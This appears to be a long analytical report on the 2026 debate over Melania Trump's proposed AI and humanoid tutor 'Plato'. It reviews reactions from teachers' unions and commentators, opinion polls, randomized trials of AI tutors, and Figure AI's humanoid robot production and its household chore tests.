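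On April 4, Melania Trump published an opinion piece on Fox News' website (Trump, 2026). She told "naysayers" to stop "fearmongering about robots" and called teachers "the foundation of education". She wrote that AI would give them more time for critical thinking, creativity and mentorship, and that it "is not intended to replace teachers with humanoids". East Wing Magazine called this a clarification of her earlier remarks, which is reasonable because she had not discussed schoolteachers in her speech.

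In the piece, she mainly argued that AI is "a great equalizer". She wrote that only wealthier families could afford tutors in the past, but AI tutoring tools could help any student, including those in remote or poor communities. This is a much better case than the one she made at the summit, largely because it is about software. She did not mention "Plato" in the piece or give any reason for a tutor to have a body.

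In reply to the equalizer argument, The Fulcrum's *Humanoid Educators Will Widen Inequality* accepts that a multilingual teacher who is always available could expand access to education, but argues that the risks outweigh the benefits. Its case is more persuasive against humanoids than against the tutoring software Melania Trump was by then defending. It also describes "Plato" as "marketed as a replacement for teachers", although no such product existed.

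She also warned that China was "aggressively integrating AI into its education" and that limits on AI in American schools would leave children at a disadvantage. Limits would do so only if the AI helps children learn, because otherwise the country that adopts it fastest will fall behind.

### Other supporters

Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, defended the robot as well as the software. In *Social Conservatives Should Have Melania’s Back on AI*, Steidler (2026) argued that robots could supplement teachers' work, especially at home and in tutoring. He added that a robot would be better than an incompetent teacher or no assistant at all. The studies of robots that taught without a teacher give his argument a little support. He also claimed that pupils' fondness for a robot assistant had "helped dramatically raise" one Arizona school's performance, but he did not name the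 school or give any figures.

Steidler complained that many social conservatives were staying out of the argument while raising undue fears about AI. No prominent religious leader appears to have addressed the proposal directly.

Kali Fontanilla, a former teacher with 15 years' experience, wrote a more combative defense for the Capital Research Center, *Why a humanoid teacher is still less scary than an activist teacher*. Her best point is about differentiation, the teachers' term for adapting a lesson to students at different levels. She says this is often impossible in a crowded classroom and that a machine working with one child at a time could help.

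Fontanilla's other arguments are weaker. She calls the idea of robots in classrooms "creepy", but prefers a "politically neutral machine" to teachers who promote left-wing causes. Somebody would still have to decide what the machine teaches about slavery or immigration, and the conservative essay in Minding the Campus quotes a City Journal article that says AI "carries its own ideological baggage". Fontanilla also writes that a $25,000 robot would be much cheaper than paying an activist teacher, which makes sense only if the robot takes the teacher's job. Weingarten had misdescribed the First Lady's speech, but at least one of its defenders was willing to consider replacing teachers with robots, as Weingarten feared.

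David Marchick, dean of the business school at American University, offered milder support. He said that employers' demand for AI skills had grown 3.5 times in three years, according to Fox News' *Melania Trump promotes AI as education tool*. This supports teaching students about AI, which a human teacher can do.

Some people who disliked the robot accepted many of the arguments for educational software. Brooke Posner, who was studying to teach mathematics and special education at Marist, told the student newspaper, Marist Circle, that AI could personalize practice and give immediate feedback, leaving teachers more time for their students. The newspaper's article, *Melania Trump’s Ideal Future For Education*, also shows how confused the public discussion had become, as it reported that the First Lady had introduced a robot called "Plato" at the White House.

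Sari Beth Rosenberg, a history teacher in New York, asked her students whether a robot could replace a teacher. In *Melania Told Us a Robot Can Replace Teachers. My Students Disagree*, Rosenberg (2026) reports that the students wanted to know who would control what the robot taught and what would happen to people who lost their jobs. None of them wanted to get rid of AI, and they suggested using it for grading and extra help. Their answers are weak evidence of what students in general think, because they all came from one teacher's students and she published the essay on a website of the American Federation of Teachers, a teachers' union.

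### The AFT's plan of May 27

The AFT's position on AI hardened that spring. In summer 2025, Weingarten had wanted the union to keep "a seat at the table" in debates over education and technology, as Sparks (2025) reported in *AFT’s Randi Weingarten on Kids’ Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives*. At the National Press Club in Washington on May 27, 2026, she called for wide restrictions. Sparks (2026) described the union as "pushing to close classroom doors to much student AI use" in the Education Week article *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*.

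The plan would ban all screens below third grade, including for online tests, unless there is a compelling reason such as a student's disability. It would ban AI that students use directly, such as digital tutors, in elementary school. Older students could use AI only under a teacher's supervision, and no one under 16 could use companion chatbots. The union also wants a tax on large technology companies, and it wants the federal government to develop safety research and teacher training independent of AI developers.

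Under this plan, an elementary school could not use "Plato", but a family probably could, because most of the restrictions apply to schools. The ban on companion chatbots would cover any AI program that simulates a human relationship, which might well include an endlessly patient teacher that responds to a child's feelings.

Weingarten called classroom technology "a huge experiment on kids". She said teachers in states that restrict phones at school had found students noticeably more engaged. She also expressed some disappointment with the union's partners. The AI companies had kept their promise not to influence the academy's curriculum, but they had been slow to accept its standards for safety, privacy and data security. Those standards would require them to change their products. Sparks's report does not connect the plan to the robot, and these reasons would have existed without the robot.

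Weingarten's position on children's use of AI became much stricter, but she did not propose to close the academy, which was for teachers, or to stop teachers from using AI. She said she was not calling for "a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks".

The plan's weakest point is that a blanket ban on digital tutors would exclude good ones as well as bad. Teachers' impressions of life without phones are also poor evidence about tutoring software. The union could have exempted any tutor that improved young children's learning in a proper trial. Rosenberg, whom Sparks also interviewed, worried that teenagers who rely on AI would never develop critical thinking, but she still wanted schools to teach them how to use it.

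### What the polls found

At the Workers First AI Summit, a labor meeting held the day after the First Lady's event, Weingarten called the event "every parent's nightmare." Polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans were wary of AI in schools but that many parents wanted some of it. The most detailed are Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* (2026) and the National Parents Union's *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026).

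| Poll | Sample | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults | March 19–23 | 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education; 27% thought the opposite |
| Ipsos | 545 teachers, mostly in kindergarten to grade 12 | April 27–May 5 | 40% saw a negative impact on education, 9% a positive one and 49% a mixture |
| The Century Foundation | 2,002 registered voters | May 21–24 | 49% wanted classroom technology and AI kept to a minimum, with government rules; 28% wanted schools to embrace proven tools, with rules; 23% wanted schools left free to decide |
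| National Parents Union | 1,527 parents of public school students | May 28–June 1 | 63% wanted their child's school to focus on teaching students to use AI effectively |

Quinnipiac finished interviewing two days before the robot appeared, so the robot cannot have influenced the poll result. The share of respondents expecting more harm than good had already risen from 54% in April 2025.

In an Ipsos survey, only 20% of teachers agreed that AI "will eventually reduce the need for teachers in K-12 education" and 68% disagreed, so most did not expect the replacement their unions were warning about. They did share the unions' other worries, and 65% agreed that AI was hurting students' ability to form real-life relationships. Just 3% said that "AI helps students who are behind catch up with their peers" described their views very or extremely well, which counts against the argument that AI is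 an equalizer. Yet 62% had used AI in their own work, and most of those said it made them more productive. The survey recorded the opinions of people who see students every day, but it did not measure what students learn.

The Century Foundation is a progressive think tank, and its question probably exaggerated support for government rules, because every option for voters who wanted little AI in classrooms also included such rules. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want classroom technology kept to a minimum, by 54% to 47%, so Steidler was appealing to a skeptical audience.

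Parents' views were harder to classify. In *Parents Don’t Hate Ed Tech. They Just Want More Balanced Use* (2026), Prothero noted that three-quarters of parents in the National Parents Union poll wanted daily limits on screen time, but a similar share thought their schools used computers and tablets about the right amount. YouGov (2026) found that 44% of parents with children under 18 expected AI to affect their own lives positively, compared with 27% of other adults.

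By September, however, the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reported that 75% of parents supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Those figures add up to 100%, so the question may not have let parents say they were undecided. A parent could also support a pause now and AI lessons later.

None of these polls asked about a humanoid teacher at home. The closest question came from an Education Week (2020) survey, where 84% of teachers disagreed that students would probably learn more if more teachers had AI-powered robots as classroom assistants. More than 90% did not think learning would improve if robots replaced chronically low-performing teachers, a choice close to the one Steidler described. The survey predates robots that can hold a conversation.

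A newer survey, from late 2025, covered robots in general, including ones that don't look human, and had 9,000 adult and 9,000 child respondents in nine countries. Among the adults, 39% were comfortable with robots helping in classrooms and 63% with robots in factories and warehouses, according to Prolific North's *Keep robots out of schools and hospitals say respondents*. Hexagon, the technology company that commissioned the survey, has a commercial interest in industrial robots. Adults slightly preferred machine-like robots to human-like ones, by 28% to 22%. Among the children, aged 8 to 18, 60% wanted an assistant to help them understand their school lessons.

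## What trials of AI tutors reported in 2026

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to Benjamin Bloom's 1984 experiment with human tutors. The reported gain was two standard deviations, which would lift the median student to about the 98th percentile. Bloom's tutors also used mastery learning, in which students must show a firm grasp of one topic before starting the next, so the result combined the effects of tutoring and mastery learning.

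Later estimates are much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring programs at roughly 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to the 62nd percentile. That is still one of the largest gains from any change schools have tried, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year. An AI tutor that came near 0.3 for a few dollars would be far more cost-effective.

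Melania Trump promised that "Plato" would "predictably" improve children's reasoning. Three large randomized trials of AI tutors published in 2026 measured test scores or grades rather than reasoning, and these did not consistently improve.

| Trial | Students | Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | Median student moves from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | 1,763 aged 13 or older | Ordinary mathematics lessons | +0.26 | 60th |
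| Tennessee, remedial mathematics | About 2,500 in middle school | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | 52nd or 53rd |
| University of Maryland, many subjects | 2,379 undergraduates | Sections of the same course without the AI tutor | -0.37 (final grades) | 36th |

### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI ran their trial in 12 government-supported schools in late 2025. Within each school and grade, they randomly chose half the mathematics classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks.

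The teacher introduced the topic, and students then worked in pairs at a tablet or computer, one typing while the other took notes. Afterward the teacher led a discussion and summarized the main points. Teachers also wrote the opening prompts that students typed into Gemini. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and administered the tests.

The 95% confidence interval around the average gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. *Teaching with Gemini* equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because students in those countries usually progress slowly, so it doesn't mean that an American student would gain an extra year of learning from eight weeks with Gemini.

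Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation that a student's first score was above average. A student who started one standard deviation above average would have gained about 0.45, and one who started one below would have gained only about 0.06. This is some evidence against Melania Trump's later argument that AI is "a great equalizer". The LearnLM team wants its tutors to narrow such gaps and suspects that weak reading, low motivation and unfamiliarity with computers held some students back.

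The trial tested a whole way of running a lesson, so some of the gain may have come from working in pairs or from better-prepared lessons. The LearnLM team calls the teachers' contributions "as essential" as Gemini's. The results support giving teachers an AI tutor to use in class, but they provide little evidence about children using one alone at home.

### Little conversation in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the nonprofit Khan Academy designed to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. In 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which included other practice software in 14 of the schools. The trial lasted two school years.

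The average gain of 0.06 to 0.08 includes students who left the remedial sessions as their scores improved. For a full year of active participation, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14, enough to reach the 56th percentile. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, preferred to "anchor on" the larger figure. That is reasonable for judging the program's effect on a student who stays in it, but the average is more useful to a district deciding whether to adopt the program.

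Neither figure shows that the AI helped. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor implies similar gains per hour of practice, and students in the trial rarely talked to Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it, the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

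In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor's chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students used it. Sal Khan, the organization's founder, had already told Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students. The whole program cost about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain could be worth paying for.

### Lower grades in Maryland

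The University of Maryland developed an AI assistant for its 40,000 students, and its provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it first. In fall 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, and they reported the results in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials each instructor selected.

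The drop of 0.37 standard deviations comes from courses in which some sections had the assistant and others did not. Across all courses, including those the researchers could compare only with similar courses, the drop was 0.29 and was not statistically significant. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations in the courses that had both kinds of section.

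The assistant's direct effect on the students who used it can't plausibly explain losses this large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and roughly 40% of those had a single session. If use of the assistant alone caused the drop, and use was about as common in the same-course sections, the average user would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to move a median student to the bottom 1% of the class.

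An official AI assistant might have encouraged students to use other chatbots for their coursework. Chance may also have affected the results, because the trial had only 30 instructors and some grade more strictly than others. Few of the courses offered real tutoring, since the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning, but it does show that students may make little use of one that a university simply provides.

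### Why the results differ

The trials covered different ages, subjects and countries, so comparing them cannot prove why their results differed. The teacher's role is the most likely reason. Teachers in Sierra Leone planned each Gemini lesson, while most instructors in Maryland left a ready-made assistant on its default setting. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports this explanation. Students whose instructors had designed AI tools for their own classes gained 0.32 standard deviations, enough to reach the 63rd percentile, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

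Teachers also affect whether students use a tutor at all. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes completed at least the 12 hours the researchers requested. Such high use is rare in educational software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a "five-percent problem," in which only about one student in 20 uses a product as its makers recommend.

Young children may need even more encouragement. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading and writing platform in elementary schools. Nearly half the children who were supposed to use it on their own never did, despite having time set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to keep children engaged raised use by only one to four minutes a week and did not raise achievement, according to Oreopoulos and Low.

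A voice and a face might encourage students to use an AI tutor. Barshay also describes Goblins, a mathematics program that lets students talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Of the 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers who had access to it, half solved at least two problems a week, and Liu, who also studied this program, suspects that the talking avatar was one reason. The same argument could favor a humanoid robot, although the Goblins avatar appears on an ordinary screen. Only 6% of the students used the program for at least half an hour a week. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students, but they may simply have been more motivated.

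It also matters whether the AI explains the work or does it. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. Students who used a version that acted more like a tutor did not show this harm. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar gap among 153 students learning to write proofs. Those with earlier access to AI support scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but no better on a midterm exam taken without AI.

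An AI tutor does not always have this effect. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam. The AI tutor raised students' scores by 0.23 standard deviations on a test they took without it.

Google reports that Gemini guided students with questions in 76% of its messages in Sierra Leone and gave direct solutions in only 2%, though another Gemini model classified the messages. In Maryland, students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%.

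Withholding answers does not always work better, however. In an experiment with 199 American college students, some received the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement and hints. The second group felt more independent but scored lower on a later test.

### The wider evidence

That experiment appears in Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review that Walker, Fesler and colleagues published in November. Of the 1,686 papers in their repository, only 52 provided strong evidence of cause and effect. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand something than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Some gains lasted up to a week, but the review found no evidence yet on whether AI tools can produce lasting ones. Only five of the 28 newest studies of student tools took place in American schools.

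The economist David Deming is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counted 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Nine of the 14 studies that had definitely registered their plans in advance were positive, almost the same proportion, which suggests that researchers are not hiding many bad results. But 14 studies is a small sample, and a count of positive results does not measure how much students learned.

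*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 earlier experiments, enough to move a median student to the 58th percentile and about two-thirds of the average gain from human tutoring. Such averages call for some caution, because an audit described in Barshay's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026) found serious flaws in published summaries of research on AI in education. A British trial of an AI tutor for science exams, described in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations, but 31% of the students who took the first test did not take the last one, and dropout was higher in the comparison group.

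Some direct comparisons with human tutors had more impressive results. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate school admission test. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reported a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. A human tutor checked the AI's messages before the pupils saw them. Pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic after help from the AI, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone.

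These comparisons covered only what happened once a student was in a tutoring session, and most of the Tennessee students rarely started one. AI tutors can apparently teach some subjects about as well as people in a typed conversation. Getting an ordinary 12-year-old to have that conversation is harder, a problem Melania Trump did not mention.

### Critical thinking

None of these trials shows that an AI tutor makes children better at independent reasoning in general. The Stanford reviewers classify results under literacy, numeracy, science and technology, other academic outcomes, and social and emotional outcomes, and have no separate category for critical thinking. In the March edition of the review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI can make learning feel easier while reducing deeper thinking.

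The British trial comes fairly close to testing the First Lady's claim, because pupils had to solve problems on a topic the tutoring had not covered. Tutors also praised the AI for drafting Socratic questions. But both topics were in mathematics, and the trial did not test whether pupils reasoned better about anything else.

Walker and colleagues also summarize an experiment in which 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an analytical essay. Students who used AI knew more about the subject, even a week later. When they wrote without AI, their essays were clearer, more relevant and better in style, but not better overall. Good analysis should presumably have raised the overall quality, so this result supports the claim only weakly, if at all.

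*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) measured critical thinking more directly, before and after students used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" for a semester. This design cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of everything else students learned in those months.

### Adapting to the student

There is better evidence that AI can adapt lessons to a student's progress. In a five-month programming course for 770 Taiwanese high school students, everyone had the same AI tutor, but some received practice problems in an order based on how they had been working. Walker and colleagues reported that these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI than students who received the problems in a fixed order. That gain would move the median student to the 56th percentile.

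The reviewers describe two studies relevant to whether AI tutors can adapt to students' feelings. In one, the AI offered help when university students appeared to be struggling, without waiting for them to ask, but this produced no significant learning benefit. In the other, a well-being app improved college students' resilience and sense of connection over six weeks but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The app did not teach school subjects, and neither study tested whether a tutor could read a child's emotions and teach better as a result.

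### Saving time

An early trial at Harvard gives some evidence that AI tutors can make lessons faster. The 194 physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class built around group activities (Harvard, 2024). They typically took 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 in the classroom. Part of this modest saving may come from the class having to keep to a timetable.

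Other trials suggest that good tutoring can take longer. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students in the same Tennessee county. Students with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. Walker and colleagues report that the AI produced a significant gain on practiced material only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a rule similar to Bloom's mastery learning. They also cite a study of Brazilian undergraduates who finished a presentation sooner with AI but then did worse on a surprise test.

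Alpha School goes much further, using personalized software to fit academic lessons into the morning. Third Way, a think tank, cites evidence that this can make students progress 2.6 times as fast on MAP tests, the same family of tests that the Tennessee researchers used, but adds that the results "cannot be generalized". Alpha's students have parents who chose the school and can afford its fees, so their progress does not show how quickly they would have learned elsewhere. It also does not separate the software's contribution from that of the adult guides.

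### The claims about "Plato"

The best-supported claims are that an AI tutor can raise test scores and adapt to what a student knows. The trials mainly studied teenagers and adults, often with a teacher or researcher organizing the work, so they provide little evidence about young children learning alone at home. Shorter lessons are possible, but none of these trials measured whether students gained time for friends or sports.

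No good evidence supports the claims about critical thinking and emotional state. The main trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so researchers could still find such benefits, especially as tutors improve.

The trials contradict the word "predictably", because similar technology produced a useful gain in one place and almost no conversation in another. They also undermine the assumption that a tutor will help children because it is "always available". Students could open Khanmigo with one click during every practice session, but they usually didn't ask it for help when they made mistakes.

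## Figure's robots in factories and homes after the summit

A humanoid would have to be able to work in a family's home before it could teach a child there. When Figure 03 appeared at the White House in March 2026, Figure AI had shown its robots doing chores only in places where they had trained. By December the company had tested Figure 03 in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robot completed 56% of its chores. The company had built more than a thousand Figure 03s by then, but families still could not buy one.

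### One robot an hour

In spring 2026 Figure announced that its BotQ factory had gone from building one Figure 03 a day to one an hour in under 120 days. The company's *Ramping Figure 03 Production* puts the total delivered by then at more than 350. Each finished robot goes through over 80 tests, including thousands of squats, shoulder presses and jogging movements that expose weak parts early. Just over 80% of the robots passed the final checks on the first attempt.

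Figure calls this a 24-fold increase, which is correct only if the factory runs day and night. The company wrote that it had "demonstrated" the hourly pace, but later totals suggest it did not sustain that pace. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Adcock told employees in early November that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03. Going from 350 robots to 1,000 in roughly six months means building three or four a day. The company may have had no reason to build faster, since it was not yet selling to consumers.

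Figure seems to have kept most of its robots. Koetsier estimates in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month* that the company shipped about 150 robots in 2025, then 60 in February 2026, 120 in March and possibly 240 in April. But Figure says in its own post that robots leaving the factory go to its research groups, to data collection, and to projects on housework and commercial work, so a shipped robot may have just moved to another part of the company. In mid-November, Adcock said that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Few of these can have been older models, because Figure had recently destroyed most of its Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel, according to Fox.

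The production announcement also described an improvement for homes with stairs. System 0, the network that keeps the robot balanced, had previously received data only about the robot's own body. The robot walked well on flat ground but needed special settings and an operator's help on stairs and ramps. Engineers have since given the network a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, built from the head cameras' images, and trained it in simulation on thousands of random terrains. Figure says the robot can now climb real stairs using the same network, without further training.

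### Sorting car parts at BMW

On June 25, 2026, BMW announced that Figure 03 would start work at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot's job, called sequencing, is to pick unsorted parts out of large containers and place them on a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. A small automated train or a transport robot then takes the parts to the workers. BMW Group (2026) did not say how many robots it would use or how fast they would have to work.

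Figure 02 had already spent most of 2025 at the plant, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW says the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months. According to the research firm Sacra's profile of Figure, the robot handled over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, or roughly one every 50 seconds.

BMW's confirmation is valuable because in 2025 the carmaker contradicted Adcock's account of the partnership, telling Del Rey that a single robot was doing one limited chore. The June announcement is more modest and comes from the customer. It is still weak evidence about how the robot would perform in homes, since a factory can keep its containers and trolleys in the same places every day and keep children away from the robot.

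### Thirty unfamiliar homes

On September 17, 2026, Figure introduced Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02. Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video on X and wrote, "We rented 30 homes in the Bay Area." Figure's robots had never been inside these homes, and the company collected no training data there.

The robot had three chores, and the rules for passing were strict. Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a detailed Chinese account of the company's own report, lists them:

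- **Tidying a living room:** the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys.
- **Folding towels:** it had to fold them completely and place them in a basket.
- **Making a bed:** it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the cover up to the top third of the bed and leave the cover flat.

A partly finished chore earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. For each chore, the company used one fixed version of the software in every home. Before each trial, an AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for that chore.

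Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version without the new early training succeeded in 9%, although Fox reports 8%. ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the judges did not know which version was running.

With 420 trials, chance could move the result by about five percentage points in either direction. The true margin is probably wider, because trials in the same house are likely to succeed or fail together. Still, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 9% and 56%.

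In the video, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half, according to a reviewer in Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). When it failed to grasp the last item, it tried again from another angle. A person helped by handing it the basket. Folding four towels took more than five minutes.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", a term for doing something without training on that particular case. Here the homes and objects were new to the robot, but engineers had already trained it to tidy, fold and make beds in other places. The test measured whether it could repeat those chores somewhere new, not whether it could learn a new chore there, such as setting the table.

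That distinction may explain some of the disagreement over the result. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry thought the system could not generalize at all. They are right if generalizing means taking on new kinds of work, which the company did not test, but unless the published results are false, they are wrong if it means coping with new rooms and objects.

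This was a clear advance on the January dishwasher video, which gave no error rate. Epoch AI's review of robot abilities covers success rates, types of failure, speed compared with a person, cost, and whether a skill carries over to new places. Figure has now published a success rate and tested its robot in new places. The accounts of its test do not explain how the robot failed in the other 183 trials. A parent would want to know, because missing one toy and falling onto a coffee table both count as failures.

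### Learning from videos of people

The large difference between the two versions came from Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. In September, more than 90,000 people were contributing each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second.

Robot developers have long lacked training data comparable to the internet text that made language models possible. Teleoperation produces excellent examples, but each hour of it takes an hour of a robot's and an operator's time. The original Helix learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation, while Index receives that many hours of video roughly every 14 minutes.

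The idea began in 2025 with the company's Project Go-Big. The property company Brookfield offered access to its real estate, including over 100,000 homes, to film people at work. A video shows how a person reaches for a cup but does not record the commands that would move a robot's joints in the same way. Engineers therefore trained Helix 2.5 in two stages. The network started with random parameters and learned from Index alone, then learned each chore from a smaller set of examples made for that chore.

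To measure what Index contributed, the company trained the second version without it, using the same chore examples, network design and training settings. This is a good experiment because only one thing changed. Success also rose steadily as the engineers used more of the Index data, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. If the pattern holds, more video should keep improving the robot, though nobody knows whether it will continue until the robot is as reliable as a family needs.

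The comparison may make Index look somewhat more impressive than it is. The 9% version had no early training, whereas the older Helix 02 began with a vision-language model that had already learned from other data. The experiment therefore shows that Index is much better than no early training, but not that it is better than the usual starting point. Comparing Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 is more useful. Helix 2.5 needed half as many examples of a chore, and ifanr reports that it did as well in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did in the one place where it trained.

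None of the tested chores, such as bed-making, made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the company had not filled the collection with them. Index is so large, however, that 1.9% of a single day's contributions in September would come to more than 900 hours of video.

### Five chores a day

Suppose a family asks the robot for five chores of this kind every day, and each has a 56% chance of success regardless of how the others go. The robot would finish an average of 2.8 chores a day, and all five on about 5.5% of days (0.56^5), or one day in 18. The table shows how these figures would change if the robot became more reliable.

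| Success rate per chore | Unfinished chores per week, out of 35 | Days when all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 15.4 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 7.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 1.8 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 95% |

A family might not mind some of these failures. If the living-room chore involved 14 toys and succeeded 56% of the time, the robot would have to handle each toy correctly about 96% of the time, so many failed attempts would leave the room nearly tidy. A second attempt would raise the success rate to about 81% if it were as likely to succeed as the first, but whatever caused the first failure would often cause another.

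Results also vary from home to home around the average. The robot might do far better in a large, plain living room than in a home with bunk beds and a narrow hallway. In either home, somebody would have to check its work, and at 56% an adult would probably have to stay nearby. That would remove much of the benefit of a robot meant to help a child while the parents were busy.

### Adcock's promises and Musk's apple

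At the company meeting in November, Adcock said a new model trained on Index might be the first sign of general intelligence in a robot. He called it "baby AGI", after artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle almost any task a person can. By then Index had grown to 37.5 million videos, and 210,000 people in 112 countries were adding 81 minutes of video every second. Adcock also announced that engineers had finished designing the next robot, Figure 04, whose hand has more motors than an entire earlier robot. Koetsier reports that the company had more than $2 billion in cash.

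The growth of Index is plausible, since the September and November figures both imply that each contributor recorded nearly four hours a week. "Baby AGI" is much harder to assess because the nickname gives no information about which chores the model can do or how often it succeeds.

In a podcast published on November 16, Adcock said he hoped that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, or by about May 2027, though he stressed that he could not promise it. The company is also buying a lot of computing power, beginning with a $3.5 billion agreement with the cloud company Nscale, but those chips will not start to arrive until the second half of 2027, after his target date.

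Two days after the podcast, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, said that most demonstrations of humanoids were staged. His example was a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved the table. On November 23 Adcock replied with a 41-second video in which Figure 03 picks up an apple, then finds it again after someone moves the table. He called the robot "zero shot and fully autonomous", according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Musk promised an authentic demonstration of Optimus within a month or two.

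The video addresses Musk's example but not his general complaint, since a company can film many attempts and publish the best one. Figure's 420 trials are much stronger evidence because the company also counted its failures. But it rented the homes, chose the chores and judged the results itself, and no outside group has tested the robot in a home. A *Forbes* profile in October found a wide gap between what the robots could do and what Adcock said they would do next. A former head of product safety at Figure is suing the company.

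### Buying one

As of early December 2026, families could not buy Figure 03, and the company had not announced a consumer price. Adcock says that consumer sales will begin only after Figure has proved the robot safe and reliable, and that families would probably lease it. Businesses can already get the robots, and Sacra estimates that they pay about $1,000 per robot per month. At that price, a lease would cost a household about $12,000 a year.

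Figure has not published how many of its robots work in homes. In its production announcement, it mentions servicing robots in "residential homes", so some have spent time there, but the only homes it has described in detail are the 30 it rented for tests. There is no public evidence that any Figure 03 works for a paying family.

1X, a competitor, is further along commercially than Figure. It takes pre-orders for its household humanoid, NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Sacra's *Figure 03 Brings Humanoids Home*. These pre-orders are not evidence that NEO can do more than Figure 03.

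The companies are harder to compare by robots shipped in 2026. Koetsier's estimates for Figure add up to about 420 from February to April, if the company reached the April number, but there do not appear to be comparable totals for 1X, Tesla or the Chinese manufacturers. Adcock named "the collective China" as Figure's closest competitor.

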